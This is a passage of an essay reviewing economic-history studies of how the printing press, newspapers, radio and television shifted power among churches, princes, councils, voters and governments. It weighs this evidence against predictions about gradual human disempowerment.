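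### A checklist for reading these studies

1. What exactly did the researchers count, and would it have changed if real authority had moved but the law had not?
2. Does the result hold for both the number and the share of decisions, and who now takes the decisions that mattered before?
3. Were the places that adopted the technology already on a different course?
4. How many independent regions does the evidence amount to?
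5. Did other places lose what the adopters gained?
6. Could the technology have changed power everywhere, including in the places used for comparison?
7. How many outcomes did the researchers try, and does the result survive another reasonable definition of power?
8. Did the institution have time to change, and did the change last?

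## The printing press: churches, cities and princes

Printing is the obvious first test because people usually cite it when arguing that information tools spread power. Johannes Gutenberg and his partners began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, in western Germany, around 1450. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) reports that by 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 European cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In a shorter account of the same research, Dittmar adds that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist printing.

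### Presses and city growth

Dittmar's study is about how fast cities grew. Printers looked for towns with rich backers and steady customers, which might have grown anyway, so Dittmar used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The mixture of lead, tin and antimony that printers used for their type was a trade secret, and nobody published instructions until 1540. Most early printers were Germans who had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle, so cities near Mainz tended to get a press sooner. In 1500, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press.

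Distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with city growth before printing, but afterwards cities farther away grew less. A city 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another (one unit on a logarithmic scale) was 6 percentage points less likely to have an early press, and it grew by about 0.03 log points less between 1500 and 1600. Dividing the second figure by the first, as in the paper mill example, gives an estimated effect of an early press on growth of 0.5 log points, or 0.58 with unrounded figures. Dittmar converts this into 78 percentage points of extra growth. The study's headline figure is lower, about 60% faster growth.

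Suppose a town of 10,000 people would have grown to 13,000 over the century without a press, which was about average growth. An effect of 0.58 log points multiplies that by 1.79, to about 23,000. A plain comparison without the instrument gives an effect of 0.19 and a town of just under 16,000. The margin of error on the larger estimate runs from almost no effect to a tripling. The advantage was mostly in port cities, and in other cities it was too small to distinguish from zero.

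As a check, Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg in place of Mainz. None of them gave a significant effect. This is only weak reassurance, because the five estimates range from −14.25 to 2.21 log points, and the first would mean that a press eliminated almost the entire population of a city. Estimates like these appear when an instrument barely predicts which cities got a press. The check confirms that printing spread from Mainz, but it can't show that distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing. Distance from any point also varies smoothly across the map, and neighbouring places most easily produce false results when a variable behaves this way.

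These growth figures don't measure power, because a city can grow when its merchants prosper or when a prince moves his court there. In Dittmar's simple comparison, being a political capital was associated with 0.95 log points of extra growth between 1500 and 1600, five times the figure for having a press. So some of the fastest growth was in places where rulers were gathering power.

Dittmar's data also include an index by the economists Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer, which classes each region as relatively free or as ruled by a largely unrestrained prince. Of the 202 cities with complete population records, 47% were in free regions in 1400, 21% in 1500 and 15% in 1700. Most of the fall came too early for printing to explain it, but the low share 250 years after Gutenberg counts against the view that the press freed Europe's cities.

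### Presses and the Reformation

The Reformation, in which Protestant churches broke away from Rome in the sixteenth century, is better evidence about power because it changed who decided what people heard in church, who ran the schools and who owned much of the land.

Cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600, according to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), which also used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press. According to an early draft (Rubin 2011), print could matter even when few people could read, because people read pamphlets aloud in inns, workshops and markets. The draft also reports that Martin Luther's works sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520.

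The estimated effect changed greatly between versions of the paper. The 2011 draft put it at 19.5 points by 1560 within the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of mostly German-speaking territories where the Reformation began, and found a much weaker effect across Europe. The next version, Rubin (2012), estimated 52.1 points by 1530, with the effect weakening through the century. The figures cover different dates and sets of cities, so they don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

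The instrument also has a problem. Many cities in the south and west of the Empire were "imperial cities", which answered only to the emperor. Because they governed themselves, they were freer to choose their religion, and 50 of the 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time. If cities near Mainz were more independent for reasons that Rubin's controls missed, the estimated effect of printing includes an effect of self-government.

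In many places a prince decided whether to convert. In *Adopting a New Religion* (2012), Davide Cantoni found that German territories, most of them under a lord, tended to convert after a strong neighbour had done so. Converting was dangerous while the emperor might still punish it, and a powerful Protestant neighbour made it safer. Cantoni concluded that the calculations of local lords mattered more than whether people had heard of the new ideas. This is compatible with Rubin's results if printing helped to start the movement and rulers determined where it lasted. Much the same view appears in the 2011 draft.

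The Peace of Augsburg, the legal settlement of 1555, let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his whole territory, and subjects who disagreed could leave. Formal authority over religion passed from one Church to the hundred or so lay princes and imperial cities that sat in the Empire's assembly, and to the bishops who ruled their own lands. This dispersed authority across Germany as a whole. But a Catholic farmer in a Lutheran duchy had no more say than before, and the person deciding for him now lived nearby and also collected his taxes.

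### Competition among printers

People in a city with a press did not necessarily hear both sides of an argument. *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) covers more than 190 German-speaking towns, only 55 of which had any printing before Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517. Most printing cities in Europe had few firms. About 40% had only one, and about a fifth had five or more, according to a preliminary paper, *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017). A set of printing equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Books were heavy, and moisture ruined them, so printers in other cities were weak competitors.

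Printers also formed cartels. The two largest firms in Venice combined in 1480, for example, though both owners died within a year and the arrangement collapsed.

Competition between printers mattered because each city council gave its official work to one firm, and at first most councils opposed the reformers. A printer who depended on council orders had good reason not to print Luther, while a rival without such orders risked little by printing him. In Strasbourg all five major firms printed Protestant works, including one whose owner was a committed Catholic.

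To measure this, Dittmar and Seabold trained a statistical classifier on the titles of works by 459 authors whose religion historians know. Titles were long in the sixteenth century, and the classifier identified an author's religion correctly 86% of the time. They then compared cities by how many printers they had in the decade before the Reformation. Within the same region, cities with two or more printers produced about 265 more Protestant publications by 1554 than cities with one, but only about 3 more Catholic ones.

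But several printers might have settled in a city because its people already liked controversy. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the deaths of printers between 1508 and 1517 as an instrument. These deaths broke up cartels and left openings for newcomers. Dittmar had found in *New media, competition and growth* that when an owner died, the firm's output fell sharply, but more firms entered the market and competition in the city increased. Because a city with many printers also has more printers to lose, Dittmar and Seabold control for the number of printers in the previous decade.

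On this method, each extra printer led to about 134 more Protestant publications and 56 more Catholic ones. It also raised a city's chance of producing at least 25 Protestant works by 14 percentage points, and at least 25 Catholic works by 24 points. Dittmar and Seabold emphasise the effect on Protestant ideas, but accept that they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on both sides. The safer conclusion is that competition produced more argument. This is still evidence against the idea that the press had one built-in political effect, because people used the same machine differently in a city with one printer than in a city with five.

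The argument sometimes led to new laws. Between 1521 and 1554, many German cities passed ordinances that reformed worship, set up public schools and reorganised help for the poor. Dittmar and Seabold estimate that a city with more early Protestant printing than another, by a typical difference between cities, was 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law. This is a correlation, but *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) reports that evidence from printers' deaths confirms the link. The 2015 version adds that competition mattered most in cities with the least independence from feudal lords.

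These ordinances are probably the best evidence that print gave people outside government some real authority. Councils that had opposed reform passed laws in favour of it after pamphlets, preachers and popular movements built up pressure. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in some cities the leading families welcomed the reformers as allies against the Church.

### Councils, merchants and scholars

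*Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* (Dittmar and Meisenzahl, 2020) follows the cities that passed such laws. It uses plague outbreaks to separate the effect of a law from the qualities of the city that passed it. An outbreak in the early sixteenth century could kill councillors and make citizens want better public services just when reformers were proposing new laws. Two similar cities could therefore end up with different laws because only one had an outbreak at that time.

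Cities with the laws trained and attracted more educated people, and they grew faster. In *The Protestant Reformation, Economic Institutions, and Development*, a summary of the research, Dittmar and Meisenzahl estimate that they were at least 25% larger by 1800. Fewer than 55% of Protestant cities passed such a law, and Protestantism made no difference to growth once the laws were taken into account. There is some doubt about whether the laws caused the growth, because plague also raises wages and leaves houses empty for newcomers, and either could affect growth on its own.

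The content of the laws matters more for decision power than how large the cities became. The laws put councils in charge of schools and poor relief that churches, monasteries and private charities had mostly run. These councils were usually small groups of merchants, patricians and guild masters. A poor family may well have been better off under the new system, but it had no more control over its relief than when monks provided it.

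Prateek Raj's *How the Postal System and the Printing Press Transformed European Markets* links the two technologies to the decline of merchant guilds in England and the Low Countries during the sixteenth century. Guilds decided who could take part in a trade, and members valued them partly as a way to learn whom to trust in distant towns. A merchant in Antwerp who could get letters and printed price lists needed the guild less. If this is right, the two technologies dispersed power, since more people could enter trade without a guild's permission.

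It is hard to say how much of the change was due to printing, because the same region was also gaining from Atlantic trade. In Dittmar's simple comparison, being an Atlantic port was associated with more growth than having a press (0.34 log points against 0.19). Antwerp, Amsterdam and London had cheap print, good postal services and ocean shipping at about the same time, so comparing them with inland cities cannot easily separate the effects of the three.

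Dittmar and Seabold (2017) also studied who became prominent. In 65 German-speaking cities, they counted people with an entry in the *Deutsche Biographie*, a national biographical dictionary. When a printer of business manuals died, competitors entered the market and the number of manuals rose. The group of people who were about 20 at the time later included 0.74 more notable people outside the nobility and the Church, compared with an average of 0.40 per group. The number of notable nobles and churchmen did not clearly change. This suggests that cheap manuals helped new people into the elite, though they tested seven age groups and found a significant result only for this one.

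Scholars also benefited. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Dittmar and Seabold report that the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing, and that professors' pay rose sharply afterwards. An additional printer in a city cut book prices by 25%, but cheaper books seem to have widened the income gap between the most educated people and everyone else.

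### Where the Church's power went

The Church lost wealth as well as its monopoly on doctrine. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) traces that wealth in Germany, where secular rulers took over enormous amounts of property when Protestant reformers closed monasteries.

Their proposed explanation is a bargain. A ruler needs people to believe that he has a right to rule, and a church can tell them so. In return the church gets land, income and privileges. For example, a duke's monasteries might own a fifth of the farmland and pay no tax on it. If he seizes the land, the bishop can condemn him from every pulpit in the duchy. Once Lutheran preachers are willing to bless his rule without asking for the land, the bishop's threat loses most of its force, and even a duke who stays Catholic can ask for better terms.

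Graduates of Protestant universities also increasingly took secular jobs, especially in administration, and more students chose secular subjects such as law. New construction shifted from churches to palaces and government offices, particularly in Protestant regions. An earlier version of the study, *Reallocation and Secularization* (2017), points out that the reformers had wanted to give religion a larger place in life.

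Land, officials and buildings together are a closer proxy for decision power than city growth is, though they aren't decisions themselves. A prince who owns a monastery's farms can pay lawyers to draft regulations and collectors to enforce them, without asking an assembly for money. This resembles prediction (c), that a change in one system reinforces changes in others. New religious ideas strengthened princes' bargaining position, which brought them wealth, and the wealth paid for an administration that made them more powerful still.

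The Church's loss also fits the dependence premise, the claim that influence depends on being needed. Princes still needed someone to justify their rule, but they no longer needed the Catholic Church in particular, and its influence fell quickly. The parallel to AI is only partial, because the Church lost its position to other clergy, so people still did the work.

Rulers did not always keep the church wealth they seized. Henry VIII took over the English monasteries between 1536 and 1540, and the Crown sold much of their land within a few decades, often to pay for wars. Many of the buyers were gentry, the class that filled the House of Commons. The seizure therefore probably strengthened the people who later limited the English king's power, whereas a German prince who kept the land had less need of an assembly.

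### Censorship and delay

By the time rulers saw what printing could do, many could no longer stop it. The Empire's assembly banned Luther's works in 1521, but enforcement was up to princes and city councils, and Luther's own prince hid him. Censorship worked better where one authority could enforce it on every printer.

In 1559 the papacy issued its first general Index of Forbidden Books. Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, collected data on the books the Catholic Church banned in this period. They found that censorship reduced the printing of forbidden authors and slowed both the spread of knowledge and the growth of cities.

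*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Fabio Blasutto and David de la Croix, 2023) follows members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750 and estimates that censorship lowered average output per scholar by about 30%, on a logarithmic measure. About half of the loss came from books that others could no longer read, and the other half from talented people choosing safer subjects. The figure relies on a model of what scholars would have written without censorship, so it is less certain than a count of banned books. But a study that counted only bans could easily miss the second half of the loss, because it would have no record of scholars who avoided risky subjects such as astronomy.

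Governments could also control print by restricting competition. In 1557 the English Crown gave the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, a near-monopoly on printing, and in return the Company hunted down unlicensed presses. This was the reverse of what happened in Strasbourg. A few privileged firms had much to lose, so the government could rely on them to police the others.

The Ottoman Empire held back printing for much longer. Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, but the sultans did not approve a press for Ottoman Turkish, in Arabic script, until 1727. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin explain the delay in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2012) by the same kind of bargain that Cantoni and colleagues describe. The sultan relied on religious scholars to justify his rule, and their standing depended partly on their control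 of religious knowledge. Mass printing would have weakened them and made it harder for the sultan to govern. In Europe, they argue, rulers had come to rely less on the Church's approval well before Gutenberg, so they had little reason to protect it from the press. The Ottomans allowed printing once the sultan had other sources of support.

The theory explains why Hebrew printing was exempt, since Hebrew books did not threaten Muslim scholars. But it rests on evidence from one empire, and there are other explanations. The historian Kathryn Schwartz has questioned whether the sultans ever formally banned printing. Low literacy and a well-organised trade in handwritten books might have kept presses unprofitable even without a ban.

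If Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin are right that rulers allowed printing where it threatened them least, comparisons of early and late adopters have a serious problem, because the places with the most printing are poor evidence of how it affects rulers who have much to lose. An instrument such as distance from Mainz addresses part of this problem within Europe, but not the difference between Europe and the Ottoman Empire.

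### Parliaments in the age of print

Van Zanden and colleagues found that in the centuries after 1450, parliaments gained power in the Netherlands and Britain but lost it in southern and central Europe. The French Estates General did not meet between 1614 and 1789. If printing generally moved power away from rulers, we would expect parliaments to have gained power there too.

The early spread of printing doesn't match this pattern. By Dittmar's count, the areas that are now Italy, Germany, France and Spain had 159 of the 205 cities with a press by 1500. The Netherlands had 11 and England had 3. Counting cities is a crude measure, since one busy city can print more books than ten small ones, and Dutch and English printers were catching up by 1600. Still, assemblies declined in most of the countries that adopted printing first and most widely.

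In England, press freedom tended to follow political change. The licensing system collapsed in 1641, when Charles I was losing control of London, and thousands of pamphlets appeared over the next few years. Licensing ended for good in 1695, several years after Parliament had replaced one king with another. The pamphlets of the 1640s also helped Parliament recruit supporters, so influence ran in both directions. A simple correlation between free printing and strong parliaments would therefore overstate the effect of printing, because Parliament's strength was partly what made printing free.

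Atlantic trade is another possible explanation for the divergence. In *The Rise of Europe*, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2005) argued that this trade enriched merchants outside the royal circle, who then demanded limits on the king. This happened only where the king was already fairly weak. In Spain and Portugal, the Crown controlled the trade and kept much of the profit. Printing may similarly have strengthened whichever groups were already in a position to use it.

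The indices compiled by Henriques, Karaman and Palma show no general shift away from rulers either, since England was an exception in combining a strong state with a constrained government. Tax registers, printed laws and trained officials helped any government that could pay for them, so cheap print may have strengthened states whether or not their rulers were constrained. No study has isolated the effect of printing on parliaments, and doing so would be hard with only about a dozen countries to compare and two centuries of wars to account for.

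### Dispersal, or a change of elites?

The answer depends on which decisions we follow.

| Decision | Who made it before | Who made it afterwards | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What churches taught in Protestant Germany | The pope and bishops | Princes and city councils | Dispersal across Germany, concentration within each territory |
| How to use monastic land and income in Protestant Germany | Abbots and religious orders | Mostly princes | Concentration |
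| Schools and poor relief in cities with the new laws | Churches, monasteries and charities | City councils | From one elite to another |
| What Italian scholars could publish | Mostly local bishops and universities | Increasingly Rome | Concentration |
| Who could join long-distance trade in England and the Low Countries | Merchant guilds | More merchants, outside guilds | Dispersal, with printing as one of several causes |
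| Taxes and laws | Rulers and parliaments together | Parliaments gained in England and the Netherlands, rulers in much of Europe | Both, with no proven link to printing |

On this evidence, printing mostly helped to move power from one elite to another, chiefly from the Catholic Church to princes, councils, merchants and university graduates. Some power also spread among people who could read, trade or sit on a council. The evidence is strongest for changes in religion and in what printers published, and weakest for taxes and laws, which matter most to a general claim about political power.

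In 1525 rebel peasants in southern Germany used the press to publish their demands, the Twelve Articles, which went through about 25 printings within months. The first article asked that each community be able to choose and dismiss its own pastor. Luther took the princes' side, and their armies killed tens of thousands of people. The lords could not have lived without peasant labour, and the peasants had numbers, a printed programme and a religious argument that many townspeople shared. They still lost, so neither cheap print nor the lords' need for their labour was enough to win them a say.

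Printing gives little support to prediction (a), because power did not consistently concentrate. It did not consistently disperse either, so this mixed finding should change belief in gradual disempowerment by less than in the earlier example, where a clear finding of dispersal reduced it from 20% to about 18%.

The Church's record helps test prediction (d), which concerns whether a loss can be reversed. The Church objected loudly, had wealthy allies and never stopped trying to recover its losses. It succeeded in Bohemia after 1620, when a Catholic emperor defeated the Protestant nobles in battle and expelled their clergy. But it never regained its lands or authority in Saxony and most of northern Germany, even though Saxony's ruler converted to Catholicism in 1697.

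## Newspapers, radio and television: voters and governments

Hardly anyone in sixteenth-century Europe could vote a government out, so people who read a pamphlet had few direct ways of acting on it. By the time daily newspapers and radio arrived, many countries held regular elections, and officials recorded votes and public spending by district. Researchers who study these media can therefore come closer to measuring decision power than historians of printing can, though most still measure something related, such as turnout.

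A mass medium can shift decision power towards voters or towards whoever controls it. Voters who learn what their representative has been doing can reward or punish him, so a politician who expects this has a reason to do what they want. But whoever controls the medium chooses what to print or broadcast, and gains decision power if those choices change how people vote or behave. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, voters would then keep the formal authority to choose a government, while an owner or a minister gained some of the real authority.

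### Newspapers and turnout

Much of the evidence that the media help voters comes from the United States. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) tracks American daily newspapers from 1869 to 2004. It compares changes in turnout in counties where a paper opened or closed with changes over the same years in other counties of the same state. Before radio, one more newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points.

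That average covers both first and later newspapers. In a 2009 version of the paper, a county's first newspaper raised turnout in presidential elections by 1.0 percentage point, and later ones added much less. The first newspaper also raised the share of eligible voters who read any newspaper by 25 points, so reading one made a person about 1.0 ÷ 0.25 = 4 points more likely to vote. In counties without a newspaper, 31% of eligible voters did not vote. If a quarter of these nonvoters read the new newspaper, they made up 7.7% of eligible voters, and the newspaper brought about 13% of them to the polls (1.0 ÷ 7.7).

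Publishers open newspapers in growing towns, which could distort the comparison. But newcomers vote less than long-time residents, so growth should lower turnout. Turnout did tend to fall in the years before a paper opened, and then it jumped. Papers devoted to finance, law or trade opened in the same kinds of places but had no such effect, and it is hard to explain both patterns as coincidence.

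Most of these newspapers openly supported a party. The Republican ticket received 48% of the mentions of presidential candidates in Republican papers and 30% in Democratic papers. Yet when a Republican paper opened, the Republican share of the vote barely moved, and Gentzkow and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than half a percentage point. Readers may have discounted news from a paper that declared its loyalties on the masthead. A companion paper, *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2008), found that households preferred newspapers that shared their politics, and that newspapers catered to local tastes but also tried to differ from their rivals.

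So newspapers led more people to vote, which is one of the main forms of explicit control, without giving publishers much influence over the result. We can't tell from turnout whether governments then treated those people any better.

### Radio and relief money

Strömberg (2004), in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, looked at who got money from the government. Between 1933 and 1935 the Federal Emergency Relief Administration paid out $3.6 billion to Americans hit by the Depression, when all levels of American government together spent around $12 billion a year. At its peak the programme reached some 20 million people. The federal government made grants to the states, and each governor divided the money among the counties.

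Strömberg's explanation starts from a model of an election for governor. Two candidates promise each county a sum per head out of a fixed state budget. A candidate gains by moving money from a county where a dollar wins few votes to one where it wins more, and stops when a dollar wins the same number everywhere. If the residents of a county are all alike, this means that

σ × t × f × u′(z) = λ

Here σ is the share of residents who hear the promise, t is turnout, and f measures how many voters are undecided enough for a small promise to sway them. u′(z) is the value of one more dollar to someone who receives z dollars, and λ is the same for every county in the state. Suppose doubling what people receive halves the value to them of an extra dollar. If 40% of residents hear the promise in one county and 60% in another, and the counties are otherwise identical, the second county gets 1.5 times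 as much per head, for example $30 instead of $20.

The data fit the model fairly well. In an earlier version, *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (1999), a county got 0.62% more relief money for each additional percentage point of households with a radio. Of this, 0.55% came directly from having more listeners, and 0.07% came through turnout, because listeners were also more likely to vote. Each additional percentage point of illiteracy reduced a county's relief money by about 2%. Radio owners were richer than their neighbours, but this doesn't explain the result. Governors gave less to rich counties, so leaving income and wealth out of the calculation makes the effect of radio look smaller.

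Strömberg reasonably treats the ability to attract public money as a measure of political power. But the state budget in the model is fixed, so whatever one county gained, other counties lost. If the model is right, radio moved influence from citizens without a receiver to citizens with one, and did not necessarily make governors more responsive to citizens in general. Access was seriously unequal in the early 1930s, when 63% of households in New Jersey had a radio but only 5% in Mississippi did. Radio eventually reached farmers and poor readers whom newspapers had served badly, and Strömberg suggests that this helped lead to policies in their favour, but the people who waited longest for a set may have lost public money in the meantime.

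Television seems to have left a similar gap. *Media activity and public spending* reports that counties twice as far as average from where the media are concentrated receive 3.4% less in federal grants per head, or about $2.8 million less a year for a typical county. But remote counties differ from others in many ways, so this evidence is weaker than Strömberg's.

### Representatives whom the press ignores

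Voters can discipline a representative only if they know what he does. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) compares members of the US House of Representatives whom newspapers covered heavily with members whom they mostly ignored. Energetic politicians make more news, which would bias a simple comparison, so the paper uses the fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts, which depends largely on where the boundaries happen to run.

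A county's fit is the average share of a newspaper's readers who live in the representative's district, weighted by each paper's share of newspaper sales in the county. Suppose one paper has 80% of sales in a county and 90% of its readers in the district, and another has 20% of sales and 10% of its readers there. The fit is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the only paper on sale comes from a big city outside the district and has 10% of its readers inside it, the fit is 0.1. The editor of the paper with 90% of its readers in the district has good reason to report on the local representative, while the editor of the big-city paper has very little.

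Where the fit was poor, voters were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate him. The representatives also did less for their districts. They testified less often at congressional hearings and voted against their party less often, and their districts received less federal money.

The boundaries are not perfectly random. According to *Information and accountability*, a post on a Harvard statistics blog, the fit between districts and newspaper markets tends to be low in big cities near state borders and in gerrymandered areas, where politicians have drawn the districts to favor a party. A representative with a safe gerrymandered seat might be lazy whatever the newspapers do. But Snyder and Strömberg also measured how well the districts fitted television markets, and that had none of these effects. If odd boundaries were the cause, a poor fit with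 television markets would probably have looked harmful too.

In a more recent study, described in Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics*, the political scientist Andrew Myers applied the same method to state legislatures, whose members most Americans cannot name. He measured how closely newspaper markets match state legislative districts. Myers argues that the decline in newspaper coverage of state legislatures may help explain why legislators have moved further apart ideologically. Fewer newspapers now cover larger areas, so these findings suggest that voters have lost influence without any politician or publisher having to plan it.

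### Television and the lost readers

Television reached American cities at different times from the 1940s on, partly because the federal regulator stopped issuing licences between 1948 and 1952. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used these differences in timing and found that television reduced turnout, accounting for between a quarter and a half of the decline since the 1950s. Over ten years, television lowered turnout by about 2 percentage points in congressional elections and 0.7 points in presidential elections, though the presidential estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

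The likely reason is that people gave up newspapers and radio for television, which had less political coverage. When television reached a market, newspaper reading, radio listening and political knowledge all fell sharply. Gentzkow and colleagues later checked how much of the effect on turnout the loss of newspaper readers could explain. Television had cut the share of people who got campaign news from a newspaper by 11.4 points. At 0.04 points of turnout for each point of readership, that would lower turnout by about 0.5 points, a quarter of the effect on congressional elections. The loss of radio listeners may explain the rest.

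Television may also have weakened the groups through which people organise. Olken found that Indonesian villages had about 7% fewer social groups for each extra television channel they could receive.

Of all the media studies, these come closest to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because each household chose the entertainment it preferred and nobody was trying to keep people from voting. But the effect was small and did not prove permanent. About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in the 2020 presidential election, the highest share since 1900, even though the country had more screens than ever. This is modest evidence against prediction (d), that societies fail to correct the drift.

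### The same transmitters under two governments

The best evidence that control of a medium can matter more than the technology comes from Germany. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2015) examines the political effects of radio before and after Hitler came to power.

German radio stations began broadcasting in 1923 and at first largely avoided politics. Around 1929 the governments of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, introduced political news that favoured the government, and they kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Adena and colleagues compared places with and without radio reception. The Nazi vote was growing nearly everywhere, but more slowly where people had access to radio.

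Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis immediately devoted the radio to their campaign for the election of 5 March. It was the last election in which other parties could compete, and it was already far from free. In those five weeks the effect of radio reversed, and support for the Nazis grew faster where people could listen.

Invented numbers can illustrate the reversal. Suppose that in November 1932 the Nazis won 32% in towns with good radio reception and 35% in towns without it, and that in March 1933 they won 44% in both. Their share rose by 12 points in the towns with good reception and by 9 points in the others, so the new broadcasts added about 3 points and cancelled the advantage that radio had earlier given the democratic parties. A researcher who looked only at the March results would miss this change and conclude that radio made no difference.

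Over the same winter, Nazi stormtroopers also beat up opponents, and after the Reichstag fire in February the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists. Comparing towns removes the effect of this violence only if it was no worse where reception was good. That is open to some doubt, because transmitters stood near large cities, where the Communists were strong and the street fighting was often fiercest. Controlling for the size and character of a town helps, but it can't account for everything that happened in five weeks. Still, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the violence had reversed the estimated effect of radio just when the broadcasters changed sides.

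The government controlled radio during both sets of broadcasts. In 1932, under Chancellor Franz von Papen, the state took over the remaining private shares in the regional broadcasting companies, so Hitler's ministers inherited a national network with no independent rival. The monopoly helped to protect democracy while supporters of the republic ran it, but it gave listeners no protection once the government changed. State ownership was nearly constant across the two periods, which suggests that having a single controller was the greater danger.

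President Hindenburg appointed Hitler on the advice of a small circle of politicians, after an election in which the Nazis had lost votes, so radio did not put him in office. Even in March, with the help of radio and the police, the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and needed allies for a majority. But control of radio did help people who already had some power to gain more. Political office gave the Nazis access to radio, which brought them votes and, later, new party members. This is the pattern in prediction (c), where a change in one system reinforces changes in others.

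Once the Nazi dictatorship was secure, anti-Semitic broadcasts led ordinary citizens to commit more anti-Semitic acts and to denounce more Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had long been strong, and they backfired where it had been weak.

### Radio and mass violence

The most extreme case is the Rwandan radio station RTLM, which called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the genocide of 1994. The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, describes it as a key outlet for the Hutu-led government. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates the station's effect using Rwanda's hills, which block the signal between the transmitter and some villages. The 2009 version of the paper compares villages whose reception differs for this reason, and uses prosecutions for genocide to measure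 participation.

The study attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the violence, to the station. The broadcasts increased militia violence in villages that could receive them, but more of the total increase came from drawing in people from neighbouring villages. Comparing villages that had reception with neighbours that did not would therefore understate the station's effect.

The main objection to these estimates is that they measure whether people could receive the station, not whether they listened. A village with a clear signal might have had few working radios, or its people might have preferred another station. Only detailed knowledge of Rwandan listening habits can show whether reception is a good substitute for listening. Hills also complicate the estimates, since a ridge that blocks a signal may slow a militia too. The number of prosecutions depends partly on how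 many witnesses survived. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus reported interviews with convicted perpetrators, most of whom said that neighbours and local officials had recruited them in person. The radio could still have had large indirect effects, because the recruiters may have been listeners. But the interviews do make the figure of 51,000 look much less certain than a direct count, and even if the figure is right, other causes account for nine-tenths of the violence.

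A recent paper examines radio's effect on state repression, which a study of only opinions or votes would miss. In *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, Gehlbach reports joint research on the years from 1920 to 1940. The research compares places with stronger and weaker radio signals, using the fact that long-wave signals travel better over some kinds of ground than others. For a typical difference in signal strength between two places, the authorities made about 40% more arrests in the place with the stronger signal and executed a larger share of the people they arrested there. The extra repression fell disproportionately on people whom the state later cleared.

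All of these regimes still needed people's cooperation, which is why they broadcast propaganda. Hitler needed votes in March 1933 and party members afterwards, and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide needed civilians who would kill. These cases therefore provide little evidence about prediction (b), which concerns people who have become less necessary. They do limit the dependence premise, because a government that can shape what people want may get their cooperation without giving them any more say.

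### Ownership, competition and elections

| Case | Who chose the content | What else people could turn to | Could voters remove the government? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American newspapers, 1869–1928 | Private owners, mostly loyal to a party | Often a rival paper | Yes | Turnout rose, party shares did not move |
| German radio, 1929–1932 | Governments of a democracy | Newspapers of every party | Yes | The Nazi vote grew more slowly |
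| German radio, early 1933 | A Nazi-led government | Opposition papers facing bans | Barely | The Nazi vote grew faster |
| RTLM in Rwanda, 1994 | Allies of the government | Mainly state radio | No | More people joined in the killing |
| Soviet radio, 1920–1940 | The state | Very little | No | Arrests and executions rose |

The pattern is clear, but there are few cases, and the conditions tend to occur together. Governments that ban rival newspapers also tend to abolish elections. Germany comes closest to separating control of the medium from the other conditions, but even there the new government was attacking the press and the opposition at the same time.

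Privately owned media can still steer voters. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in some American towns but not others. *The Fox News effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns that got it. This implies that the channel persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers, depending on how the audience is counted. Talk radio seems to have had a similar effect. In 1987 the federal regulator repealed a rule requiring broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and conservative talk shows spread quickly. In 2010, eight of the ten most popular radio hosts were conservative and none were liberal. Pienkny used the popularity of talk radio in each market before the repeal to study the effect on voting, and found that counties with more exposure to the new programmes shifted towards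 the Republicans in later elections for president, Senate and House.

These results are less reassuring than the finding about partisan newspapers. Readers may have found it easier to discount a newspaper that openly belonged to a party, or those in towns with two papers may have heard both sides more often than radio listeners did. It is also unclear how much power the broadcasters gained. DellaVigna and Kaplan note that viewers may have learned something that rational voters would take into account, in which case the effect could be temporary.

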